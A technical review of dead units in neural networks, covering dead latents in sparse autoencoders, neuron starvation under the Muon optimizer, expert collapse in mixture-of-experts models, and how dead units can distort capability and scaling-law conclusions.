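Mean-centring starts the shared bias at the average activation instead of at zero, so the autoencoder doesn't have to learn that average. This removes the constant shift that keeps latents from activating at the start of training. Simon and colleagues usually use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because it works better than the mean on some models. The change adds no computation when the autoencoder runs.

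In the middle layer of the protein model ESM3, mean-centring cut the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to near zero and kept it there throughout training. In the ordinary autoencoder, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training, and AuxK reduced this to about 25%. In models whose average activation is small, such as GPT-2, mean-centring hardly changed the share of dead latents.

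Bricken and colleagues had already started the bias at the average, but later Anthropic recipes dropped the step, and nobody had explained when it mattered. Even with this step, Anthropic's wide autoencoders in 2023 had many dead latents, and Simon and colleagues found that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can still kill latents that start out healthy.

They tested whether centring also produced more useful latents, using 187 known biological properties of proteins. A property counted as found if a simple classifier given only one latent could detect it with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and its maximum is 1.

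| Latents in the dictionary | Properties found, uncentred | Properties found, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary found more properties than an uncentred one four times its size. If about three-quarters of the larger dictionary was dead, as in the training run above, it had about 2,048 live latents, the same as the small centred one. The difference between 73 and 100 would then come from what the live latents had learned. This is plausible because a large average leaves many of the surviving latents active on almost every input, so they carry little information about any one protein. The test covers one layer of one model and only properties that a related protein model was already known to represent.

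Even with mean-centring, about 58% of the dictionary latents for the genomic model Evo1 were still dead after training, because nearly all the variation in the model's activations lies along a few directions.

Whitening fixes this second problem by rotating the activations onto their main directions of variation and dividing each component by its standard deviation, so that all directions vary equally. It removed every initial death in Evo1 and in the other affected layers. Simon and colleagues recommend it when the number of directions that matter, measured after centring, is below about 2% of the total.

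Whitening also changes the autoencoder's reconstruction target, and with it how much an error in each direction counts. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and another has 1. Before whitening, an error of 1 counts equally in both. Afterwards, an error of 1 in the second direction counts as much as an error of 100 in the first. If the weak direction contains mostly noise, the autoencoder may use latents to describe that noise. A 2025 study cited in the same paper found that whitening improved latent quality on a standard benchmark, so the risk may be small for typical language models, but Evo1 is an extreme case.

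### Changing the design of the autoencoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, attribute dead latents to a mismatch between what a latent detects and what it writes. They take the dot product of each latent's encoder weights with its dictionary entry. In ordinary autoencoders, this value is close to 1 for many latents but close to 0 for a substantial group. Latents with low values tend to be harder to interpret, although the correlation is weak (0.32).

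Their method fixes the score at exactly 1. If d is the dictionary entry and a is a vector that training can change freely, the encoder weights are

w = a + d · (1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²

Taking the dot product of both sides with d gives a · d + (1 − a · d) = 1. Initializing the encoder weights to a dictionary entry of length 1, as AuxK's companion remedy does, also gives a score of 1, but ordinary training can then change that score.

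The constraint ensures that adding d to the input always raises the latent's sum by 1. It doesn't guarantee that the latent will fire, because a very negative bias or a large average can still keep the sum below zero. In tests on the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, however, almost no latents were dead with the constraint, compared with about 20% in ordinary autoencoders with 4,096 latents. Reconstruction also improved, and autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned more similar dictionaries.

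Brzozowski and Chung tested the dictionaries' usefulness on a classifier that had learned to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting a person's profession. They switched off the latents that carried the cue and measured how well the classifier did without it. On Pythia, the constrained dictionaries did better at every sparsity level tested, but on Gemma, ordinary ones did slightly better when about 110 or fewer latents were active per token.

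Wieciech and colleagues let latents take negative values, so a latent whose sum is strongly negative can fire with its direction reversed, where a ReLU would have set it to zero. They compared 16,384 of these signed latents with 32,768 ordinary gated ones. With 64 active per token, the share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower among the signed latents in all six combinations of model and location, and the reconstructions were about as good.

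They expected a signed latent to represent opposites, such as pressure that is too high or too low. But in a blinded audit, raters could rarely name opposite meanings for a latent's two sides. The same was true of the other designs they tested, so signed latents are not unusually confusing. The audit suggests that signed latents stay alive mostly for geometric reasons, not because the language model contains many pairs of opposites.

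*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* proposes two changes to the L1 penalty. One adds a penalty on squared activations, which makes the best set of latents change more smoothly from one input to the next. The other gives each latent its own L1 penalty, larger for latents with weaker average activations. A latent whose average activation is a hundredth of that of the strongest latents gets ten times the basic penalty. On its own, this second change favours latents that are already active, so the method introduces it only after several thousand steps.

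On Llama 3.1 8B, the method kept far more latents alive than TopK without AuxK, but its reconstructions were worse.

| Active latents per token | Dead, TopK | Dead, new penalty | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 32 | 88% | 55% | 51% | 20% |
| About 64 | 80% | 45% | 58% | 40% |
| About 128 | 80% | 39% | 66% | 47% |

In the last row, the dictionary trained with the new penalty had about 80,000 live latents, compared with about 26,000 for TopK, but it explained much less of the model's activity. The paper argues that better use of the dictionary makes up for this, but it leaves a full test of whether people can interpret the latents to future work.

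The most pessimistic results come from images. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) attached an autoencoder with 8,192 latents to a model of simple computer-generated scenes and gradually reduced the number of active latents per image from 500 to 50. On Shapes3D, a set of coloured 3D shapes, 63% of latents were dead by the end, even though training included steps to revive them. Another 100 passes through the data recovered only about 3%. On dSprites, a simpler set of flat shapes, 34% were dead and none recovered.

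Roy and colleagues conclude that such losses are intrinsic to extreme sparsity, but their experiments do not establish this:

- They count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one image in 1,000. With 50 of 8,192 latents active per image, the average latent fires on only six images in 1,000, so some of the "dead" ones may be rare but working.
- They reinitialize dead latents only while more than half the dictionary is dead. On dSprites, which ended at 34%, this step may never have run.
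- They continue to train the image model along with the autoencoder, so its activations keep changing, as they do for a codebook.
- They did not use AuxK, and their autoencoder has no shared bias to subtract a large average.

Six properties, such as colour, size and shape, also fully determine every Shapes3D image, so a dictionary of 8,192 latents may be larger than the data needs.

### Are revived latents useful?

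Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if a dictionary has more latents than the model has concepts, the extra latents must either stay unused or duplicate others. Forcing them all to fire would then replace dead latents with redundant ones. Zhang and Wang therefore treat the absence of dead latents as only one of five requirements. The others are that each latent represents one concept, no two latents represent the same concept, the dictionary covers all the concepts, and few latents fire at once.

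Experiments on artificial data with known features give the clearest evidence that preventing death can help. Simon and colleagues generated data from 100 known directions in 50 dimensions, with a large average. They matched each true direction to the most similar dictionary entry and averaged the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. The centred autoencoder scored 0.97 and the uncentred one 0.38. A dictionary of 100 random directions would score about 0.35, so the uncentred autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the true features. The centred one had as many latents as features, so reviving latents did not leave it with more latents than it needed.

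Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a better revival method on a more realistic dataset, where the features outnumber the latents four to one. They used Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first 128 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to all 4,096. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the small residual left by the full dictionary, even a dead latent among the first 128, whose group leaves a much larger residual. When they gave each group its own auxiliary loss, fewer latents died and the live ones matched the true features better, especially when only a few latents could be active at once. The architecture stayed the same, so this is good evidence that suitable training for dead latents can improve a dictionary.

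In the same benchmark, the number of dead latents was a poor way to compare designs. Matryoshka autoencoders had the most dead latents when few could be active, but at their best setting they detected the true features more accurately than any other design, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. The matching pursuit autoencoders described earlier showed the reverse pattern. Even the best dictionary was less accurate than ordinary classifiers trained on the known labels, which scored 0.97 on the more common features. Some of the remaining errors must therefore come from latents that fire at the wrong times.

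Real models provide similar counterexamples. Simon and colleagues rescaled each token's ESM3 activations to a standard size instead of subtracting the average. This cut the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, slightly better than AuxK, but they found fewer biological properties in this dictionary than in the one with 75% dead. In the SmolLM3-3B case where 84% of the gated latents were dead, Wieciech and colleagues had about 5,400 live latents in the ordinary dictionary and 16,400 in the signed one, but the signed dictionary explained only 1.5 percentage points more of the variance.

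The most active latents may need as much attention as the dead ones. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied about 8% of the total activation on an input, even in dictionaries with thousands of latents. The latents with the largest share of activation were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, problems that reviving dead latents does not by itself correct.

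Most of these experiments compare whole dictionaries, so they can't separate the value of the revived latents from changes in the others. A more direct test would be to mark the latents that die during training, revive a random half, and leave the rest dead. Researchers could then check on new data whether the revived latents detect features that no other latent does, and whether removing them makes the reconstruction worse.

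## Dead units in released models and large training runs

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers trained to study. Released language models cost far too much to retrain with one setting changed, but researchers can count the inactive units in the published weights, and a few developers have described how the experts in their models behaved during training. This evidence shows that dead units occur in full-size models, but it is much less useful for determining what causes them.

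### Silent neurons in OPT

The best-known survey of dead neurons in language models is *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023). It examined OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, now mainly of historical interest. OPT uses plain ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero and the test for dead neurons needs no threshold. The researchers ran more than 20 million tokens of text through the models, including encyclopedia articles, legal texts, medical abstracts, mathematics problems, forum posts and computer code.

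In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. Each layer has over 35,000 neurons, so about 25,000 were silent in each of these layers. Larger models generally had more silent neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. All the silent neurons were in the first half of the network.

Voita and colleagues suggest that this happens because early layers mostly detect shallow patterns, such as particular words, and a large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns their own neuron. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each responded to only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The researchers leave open whether a silent neuron would respond to a pattern so rare that it never came up in 20 million tokens, or cannot fire on any text.

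A larger sample would help to show whether the silent neurons detect rare patterns or are completely dead. By the 3/N rule, a neuron that is silent for 20 million independent tokens could still fire on up to 3 in 20 million. As the sample grows, the number of silent neurons should keep falling if many of them detect rare patterns, and level off if they are completely dead.

In some cases the weights alone can settle the question. In most OPT models, layer normalization comes just before each feed-forward layer. It turns the input into a vector x̂ whose length is at most √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and then multiplies each dimension by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift s. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, this gives

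sum = w · (g ⊙ x̂ + s) + b ≤ √d · ‖w ⊙ g‖ + w · s + b

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. If the right-hand side is negative, no text can activate the neuron. If it is positive, the question stays open, because real inputs may never come close to the direction that suits the neuron best.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model does not fit the rare-pattern explanation well. It has no dead neurons, although both smaller and larger OPT models do. Its developers placed layer normalization after each block instead of before it. If dead neurons were simply slots for rare patterns, it is not obvious why this change should eliminate them. One model is not conclusive evidence, but it suggests that the number of dead neurons depends on the architecture as well as the data.

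The survey also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the words are. A check that skipped the beginning of each document would count these neurons as dead.

### How Muon can starve a neuron

Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons they found in newer language models to tiny updates from the Muon optimizer. Developers have used Muon for several of the largest open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.

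Muon updates a whole weight matrix at a time. It starts from a running average of the gradient, M, which it treats as a product of three matrices:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1. Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strong M is in each direction. Muon sets all the singular values to 1 and uses the resulting matrix, UVᵀ, as the update. A direction with a weak gradient therefore gets as large a step as one with a strong gradient.

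An update that takes equal steps in every direction can still take unequal steps for different neurons. In a feed-forward layer, each weight matrix that feeds the neurons has one row per neuron and one column per input dimension, usually with several times as many rows as columns. The table shows an example with three neurons and two inputs.

| | Row of the gradient | Row of Muon's update |
|---|---|---|
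| Neuron 1 | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.00) |
| Neuron 3 | (0, 0.01) | (0, 0.01) |

The gradient for neuron 1 is ten times as large as the one for neuron 2. Muon removes this difference because the two gradients point in different directions. Neurons 2 and 3 share a gradient direction, so Muon rescales them together, and the update for neuron 3 stays 100 times smaller than the one for neuron 2.

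The squared length of a row of UVᵀ is called its leverage. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m larger than n and no singular value equal to zero, the leverages add up to n and their average is n/m. Nothing forces them to be equal, so some rows can have a leverage close to zero. In a square or wide matrix, by contrast, every row of UVᵀ has length 1 and no neuron can fall behind. Dewulf and colleagues prove that in a tall matrix the leverage of a row is at most

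(length of the row in M)² / (smallest singular value of M)²

A neuron with a tiny gradient therefore gets a tiny update, unless M also has a direction in which it is very weak.

The problem can then sustain itself, because a neuron whose incoming weights hardly change may keep contributing little to the output. Its outgoing weights then also get little gradient, and if they are small, they pass little gradient back to the neuron. Adam is less prone to this because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

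To test the explanation, the researchers trained models with 340 million parameters, using either Muon or U-NorMuon, a variant that rescales the rows of every tall matrix's update to the same length. With Muon, the neurons split into two groups, one with leverages near n/m and one with leverages near zero. The split appeared early in training, and the neurons with the lowest leverage never recovered. With U-NorMuon, the low-leverage group did not appear. The models had the same architecture and training data, so this is good evidence that unequal updates killed the neurons.

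### Dead neurons in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two released models trained with Muon. One was Essential AI's Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters and no experts. The other was Laguna-XS.2, the mixture-of-experts model described earlier. Neither developer had published its training data, so the researchers used public collections of web text, code and mathematics instead.

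For Rnj-1, they froze the weights and accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps, as Muon would have done. They classed a neuron as dead if it met two conditions:

- its leverage was below 1% of the average in both of the matrices that feed it
- its average activation was below 5% of the layer's median

The researchers chose these cut-offs because they had worked accurately for identifying dead neurons in the researchers' own models. In the later layers of Rnj-1, some neurons had low leverage but strong activations, so under the activation test the researchers did not count them as dead.

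Rnj-1 had between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons out of 524,288 on each of the four datasets. At least 99.8% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. The overlap was just as high in Laguna-XS.2, where about 28.6% of the first layer was dead. This makes it unlikely that the neurons specialize by subject, but the test cannot rule out that some respond to patterns that are rare in all four datasets.

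About 1% of Rnj-1's neurons were dead, and these were concentrated in the early layers. Beyond the tenth layer, fewer than 0.1% of each layer's neurons were dead.

Laguna-XS.2 also let the researchers test the theory about matrix shape. Its first layer is an ordinary feed-forward layer with tall matrices, while its later layers contain many small experts with wide matrices. According to the theory, Muon should starve neurons in the first layer but not in the experts. The researchers found no dead neurons in the experts.

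### Does keeping neurons alive improve the model?

U-NorMuon prevents neuron death, but it rescales the rows after Muon has equalized the singular values, which makes the singular values unequal again. This may be harmful, because in the 340-million-parameter models the loss was lower when the singular values were closer to equal. Equalizing them with a crude approximation gave a validation loss of 2.607, and equalizing them with an exact calculation gave 2.577.

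Dewulf and colleagues designed another optimizer, Aurora, to make row norms equal and singular values equal at the same time. For each tall matrix, it rescales the rows, equalizes the singular values, and repeats these steps two or three times. On eight GPUs, the version that repeats them twice slowed the training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model by less than 1%.

The table compares models of that size after training on 100 billion tokens. NorMuon is an older method that rescales rows using a running average of their sizes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

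| Optimizer | MMLU | Average of the other seven tests | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 29.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
| NorMuon | 30.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |
| U-NorMuon | 29.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Aurora | 38.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 |

U-NorMuon and Aurora both eliminated the dead neurons, so neuron death cannot explain why Aurora's average score was 1.7 points higher than U-NorMuon's. U-NorMuon's average was also half a point lower than Muon's. Nearly all of Aurora's lead over Muon comes from MMLU, and the two are practically level on the other seven tests.

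Some of these differences may be noise, since the comparison has one score per optimizer and no margins of error. In *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, Zhang and Lin (2026) trained a model with 1.38 billion parameters three times each with Muon and NorMuon. The average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.4 points for Muon and 0.2 for NorMuon. As a rough guide, then, a half-point gap between two single runs is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zhang and Lin also found that NorMuon scored higher than Muon, 57.1 to 56.3, whereas Dewulf and colleagues had found that it scored lower.

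The evidence for equal updates is stronger on loss, which is a steadier measure than test scores. At 340 million parameters, U-NorMuon lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561, although average test scores rose by only 0.2 points. In Zhang and Lin's shorter runs of a 1.38-billion-parameter model, the test loss was 2.3587 with Muon, 2.3442 with NorMuon and 2.3435 with Aurora. Repeating the training in their longer runs changed the loss by less than 0.001, so both improvements over Muon are clear, but the difference between NorMuon and Aurora is not.

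They also equalized the updates in one type of matrix at a time:

| Matrices with equalized updates | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None (Muon) | 2.3587 |
| Attention only | 2.3572 |
| Feed-forward input only | 2.3448 |
| Feed-forward output only | 2.3463 |
| All (NorMuon) | 2.3442 |

This is close to what the theory predicts. The attention matrices in this model are square, so Muon already gives their rows nearly equal updates and there is little to correct. Each neuron has a row in the feed-forward input matrix and a column in the output matrix. Equalizing updates across either those rows or those columns gives every neuron a comparable update, and either change brought most of the benefit.

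Even so, the improvement may not come from preventing neuron death. Zhang and Lin did not count dead neurons, and equalizing the rows also gives larger updates to some neurons that were learning normally and smaller updates to others. Those changes could lower the loss by themselves.

Equalizing updates across rows can also slow training. Zhang and Lin prove that for a matrix with m rows, NorMuon needs on the order of m times as many steps as Muon in the worst case. Their proof uses a gradient that is much larger for one row than for the others, so equalizing the rows puts most of each step where there is little to gain. In a simpler artificial problem with 512 rows, Muon reduced the loss by a factor of about 500,000 in 1,000 steps, and NorMuon by a factor of about 13,000. With eight rows, the two methods did equally well. A neuron can have a small gradient because it has little left to learn,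 and a larger update is then wasted on it.

Aurora's advantage over Muon in training loss grew as Dewulf and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers. This fits the theory, because wider layers have taller matrices, which leave more room for unequal rows. It does not confirm the theory, because changing the width also changed the total number of parameters.

### Expert collapse in Trinity Large

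Developers rarely publish accounts of failed training runs, but *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first few attempts to train Trinity Large broke down. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Each of its expert layers has one expert that is always active and 256 routed experts, of which it uses four per token.

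At first, the loss fell as expected and the load on the experts looked roughly balanced. Then the routing drifted. MaxVio, the excess load of the busiest expert relative to the average, was stable for a while, then climbed suddenly as experts collapsed. The loss and evaluation scores stopped improving.

MaxVio rises sharply when many experts collapse at once. If half of the 256 experts received no tokens and the rest shared the tokens equally, MaxVio would be 1. If every token went to the same four experts, it would be 63. However, an early reading near zero evidently did not guarantee that the load would stay balanced.

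The developers first tried three separate remedies. They lowered the learning rate, stopped applying weight decay to the normalization parameters, and increased a small constant that prevents division by very small numbers in the normalization layers. Each change helped for a while, but the collapse came back. With little time left, they made six changes at once:

1. They replaced the rule for adjusting the experts' biases with a new one, called SMEBU.
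2. They switched some calculations from an 8-bit number format to a more precise 16-bit one.
3. They added a z-loss, which penalizes large scores at the model's output.
4. They added a weak load-balancing loss for each sequence.
5. They increased the number of ordinary feed-forward layers at the start of the network from three to six.
6. They stopped tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same training sequence.

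Because the standard rule changes each bias by a fixed amount, the biases can never settle, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this constant jitter made training unstable. SMEBU makes the change depend on the size of the imbalance. If n_i is the number of tokens expert i receives and n̄ is the average, the basic change is

0.0005 · tanh(2 · (n̄ − n_i) / n̄)

An idle expert's bias rises by about 0.00048, while the bias of an expert with 10% too many tokens falls by only about 0.0001. The tanh function limits the size of each change. In preliminary tests without this limit, the load evened out quickly but training later became unstable. SMEBU also subtracts the average change across all experts and smooths the changes over successive steps.

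After the six changes, the load stayed balanced and the loss fell smoothly for the rest of the 17 trillion training tokens. The developers did not have time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which were necessary. SMEBU was designed for the problem, but the 16-bit format or the separation of documents might have removed a disturbance affecting the router. Several changes may have been needed together.

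A bug set the weight of the z-loss to zero instead of the intended 0.0001, so the z-loss cannot have kept the early part of the successful run from collapsing. The developers introduced it later because the largest output scores kept growing, and had to use a weight of 0.000001 because larger values destabilized the model. It may have helped keep the later part of the run stable.

The report on Trinity Large does not say how many experts collapsed or whether the collapse began before the loss levelled off. Dead experts may have caused the plateau by reducing the model's capacity. Some other instability may instead have damaged the routing and the rest of the model at the same time.

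Trinity Large was also trained with Muon. Its expert matrices are square, so they should be safe from the row problem that Dewulf and colleagues describe. The six dense layers at the start have four times as many neurons as input dimensions, a vulnerable shape. The developers doubled the number of these layers to protect the experts, which may have exposed more neurons to the row problem. Dewulf and colleagues did not test this model.

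### Removing experts from released models

Deleting experts from a finished model directly tests how much they contribute. The two tests below removed experts that were, or might have been, in use.

The Hugging Face model card *Qwen3-16B-A3B*, by the developer kalomaze, describes an experiment on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Kalomaze measured how often the router picked each expert on a varied personal collection of text, then removed the 64 least-used experts in every layer. Without further training, the model could still write "semi-coherently" with half of its experts gone. That description implies clear damage, so the deleted experts were doing something. The model card gives no test scores.

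Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, measured the effect of blocking experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts and uses eight per token. They prevented the router from selecting the experts with the smallest weights, rather than those it used least, and then asked the model to translate computer programs from one language to another. An output passed if it was identical to the full model's output, even if both were invalid, or if it was valid code and very similar to the full model's output.

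| Experts blocked | Number blocked | Outputs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in all 40 layers | 3,040 | 150 of 300 |
| 40% in the last ten layers | 1,020 | 249 of 300 |
| 50% in the last five layers | 640 | 250 of 300 |

In a separate test on 500 other programs, 419 outputs passed with half of the experts in the last five layers blocked. Comparing the table's first two rows exaggerates the effect of depth, because the first row involves three times as many experts as the second. A fairer comparison blocked 40% of the experts in ten layers at a time. Of 100 outputs, 64 passed when the blocked experts were in the first ten layers, and 80 passed when they were in the last ten.

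The late experts were expendable, but they do not appear to have been dead. The router's weights in these layers were widely spread, with an entropy between 5.30 and 5.35, equivalent to about 200 to 210 equally weighted experts out of 256. Sharma and colleagues suggest that when one expert is blocked, its tokens go to others that do similar work, which would make the late experts redundant.

The test also measures similarity to the full model's output, not correctness. A different but equally good translation would fail, so the test may overstate the damage. But it covers only code translation, so experts that matter for other tasks could be missing without affecting the result.

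An expert's usage is a poor guide to how much harm removing it would do, because the harm also depends on whether another expert can take its place. Suppose one expert handles 5% of tokens and has a close substitute, so deleting it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.01. Another handles 0.1% of tokens and has no substitute, so deleting it raises the loss on them by 2. Deleting the first expert raises the average loss over all tokens by 0.0005. Deleting the second raises it by 0.002, four times as much, and the increase is confined to the few tokens that expert handled.

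An expert can also look unimportant because it is only needed at one stage of a task. Sharma and colleagues recorded routing in a related model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many experts were active in both stages, but some were active mainly during the reasoning and others mainly during the answer. If answers make up 5% of the tokens and an expert handles 10% of answer tokens but no others, it handles 0.5% of all tokens, compared with 3.1% if all experts were used equally. Pruning by overall use would probably remove it. The researchers did not test whether removing such experts makes the answers worse.

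### Why the cause is hard to identify

The counts of dead neurons in released models fit the Muon explanation, but they also fit others. In OPT, Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2, the inactive neurons were all or mostly in early layers. OPT is older than Muon, so neurons in early layers can become inactive without it. Rnj-1's later layers have almost no dead neurons, even though its developers used Muon throughout. Muon may therefore cause neurons to die only when something else has already made their gradients small. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the number of dead neurons depends strongly on the scale of the initial weights and model size.

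The comparison within Laguna-XS.2 has the same problem. Its tall matrices are in the first layer and its wide ones in the later layers, so either shape or depth could explain why only the first layer has dead neurons. Testing a model with wide matrices in its early layers and tall ones in its later layers would separate the two explanations.

The final weights also do not show when a neuron died. It may never have learned anything, or it may have been useful early in training and stopped being useful later. If developers published the weights they save during training, others could see when neurons died and what they did before that. But timing alone would not establish a cause, because a rise in the learning rate or a change in the data might affect the neurons and the loss at the same time.

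It would be easier to find out whether the dead neurons are wasted capacity. Researchers could continue training two copies of the published Laguna-XS.2 weights on the same data, after resetting the dead neurons in one copy as ReDo does. If that copy reached a lower loss, the neurons would have been usable capacity. The result would not explain why they died.

The obvious experiment for Trinity Large is to repeat the training, leaving out one of the six changes each time. That would be affordable only with a much smaller model, which would first have to show the same collapse. The developers' smaller models, with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, completed training with close to the standard bias rule. These models used eight of 128 experts per token, a share four times as large as in Trinity Large, so the collapse may only appear when a model is very large, very sparse, or both.

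## Whether unnoticed dead units distort conclusions about capability

A test score measures the capability of a network as trained, including any dead units. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, later finding that a quarter of one layer is dead doesn't change that result. Dead units can distort conclusions when researchers treat the score as evidence of potential capability, which is what the same design could do with better training or what the same network could still learn. They can also distort conclusions that researchers draw from the units themselves.

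The cases below differ in how strong their evidence is. "Shown" means researchers counted or repaired the dead units and a conclusion changed. "Likely" means the evidence suggests that dead units distorted the conclusion, but another explanation is possible. "Conjectured" means nobody has made the decisive comparison.

### Hierarchical and single-level quantizers

VQ-VAE-2, a 2019 successor to the VQ-VAE, quantizes an image on two grids, a coarse one for overall layout and a fine one for detail. Researchers have often credited this hierarchy with better reconstructions. But the network computes the coarse grid from the same features as the fine one, so the coarse grid adds no independent information about the image. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, from January 2026, tests whether the advantage came from better use of the codebooks instead.

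The researchers first gave both designs the same nominal capacity:

- The hierarchical encoder produced a 64 by 64 grid and a 32 by 32 grid, with 128 numbers at each position. The single-level encoder produced one 64 by 64 grid with 160 numbers at each position. Both come to 655,360 numbers per image.
- The single-level codebook had as many entries as the two hierarchical codebooks combined.

They then applied the same repairs to both designs. They initialized entries as copies of encoder outputs, and moved any entry with too few assignments over ten batches to an average of recent encoder outputs. They also cut the entries from 64 dimensions to 16 and quadrupled their number. On ImageNet, each step reduced the reconstruction error and raised usage perplexity, and all the repairs together nearly closed the gap between the designs.

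The hierarchical model still had a PSNR 0.3 to 0.5 decibels higher in all eight settings. The researchers call the results comparable, but such a consistent lead needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that the models were not matched exactly, since the hierarchical model sends 5,120 codebook choices per image and the single-level model sends 4,096. The table also gives the number of bits needed to transmit those choices without further compression, for entries with eight dimensions.

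| Single-level entries | Bits per image | PSNR | Hierarchical entries | Bits per image | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40,960 | 34.1 | 2 × 512 | 46,080 | 34.5 |
| 2,048 | 45,056 | 34.5 | 2 × 1,024 | 51,200 | 34.9 |
| 4,096 | 49,152 | 35.0 | 2 × 2,048 | 56,320 | 35.4 |
| 8,192 | 53,248 | 35.3 | 2 × 4,096 | 61,440 | 35.8 |

In each row, the hierarchical model uses 12–15% more bits. Its lead disappears when the two models use similar numbers of bits. The single-level model with 2,048 entries and the hierarchical model with 2 × 512 both score 34.5. The single-level model with 4,096 entries scores 35.0, and the hierarchical model with 2 × 1,024 scores 34.9.

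Poor codebook use therefore probably explains part of the advantage credited to hierarchy, but this has not been shown. The repairs helped both designs, and the researchers did not rerun the older comparisons that had favoured hierarchy. The result also covers only pixel accuracy, so a hierarchy may still help a second model that learns to generate images from the codes.

### Designs that seem to stop improving with size

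If the units added to a larger model die, the design seems to have reached its limit, even when more working units would improve it. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (2024), which introduced SimVQ, contains an example. SimVQ kept all its codebook entries in use, and its rFID improved from 3.67 with 1,024 entries to 2.98 with 8,192, 2.24 with 65,536 and 1.99 with 262,144. An ordinary VQGAN with 65,536 entries used only about 920 of them and had an rFID of 3.74. Judging by that result alone, a codebook of more than about a thousand entries would seem pointless.

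The effect is established in this case because the models differed only in the quantizer. Shazeer and colleagues found something similar in an early mixture-of-experts test, where 256 experts without balancing did no better than 32 with it.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models of several sizes, that predicts the loss of larger ones. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when the fit uses the nominal size. Suppose that the loss depends on the number of live units, U:

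loss = 1 + 10 / √U

Suppose also that each time the developers quadruple the model, the number of live units only doubles.

| Nominal units | Live units | Loss as trained | Loss if every unit were live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 6,400 | 800 | 1.35 | 1.13 |

Here U = 10√N, where N is the nominal number of units. Substituting this into the formula gives

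loss = 1 + 3.16 / N^0.25

The fit is perfect, but its exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.5. It predicts that reaching a loss of 1.1 takes a million units, when 10,000 would be enough if every unit were live. The prediction is correct for the design as trained, provided that units keep dying in the same pattern, but the exponent is not a property of the architecture.

A wrong exponent can also mislead developers about how to spend their compute. In the usual formula, the loss has a second term that shrinks with the amount of data, D, as 1/D^β. The best model size then grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), where α is the exponent for model size. With β = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model 10 times larger if α is 0.5, and 22 times larger if α is 0.25. Developers who wrongly relied on the lower α would spend the compute on units that mostly die.

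The error depends on how the number of dead units changes with model size. If half the units die at every size, the exponent stays at 0.5 and only the coefficient changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the same is true of any constant error in the parameter count. If the number of live units never exceeds 400, the loss levels off at 1.5, and the fit wrongly implies that no model could reach a lower loss.

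Researchers disagree about how much the method of counting parameters matters in practice. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the exponent for the best model size fell from 0.75 to 0.56 when the researchers counted all parameters instead of leaving out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that such choices make little difference. Both papers are about which layers to count, not dead units. OPT's larger models generally had more silent neurons, so dead units could distort the scaling laws of language models, but this remains a conjecture. Testing it would require counting live neurons at every model size.

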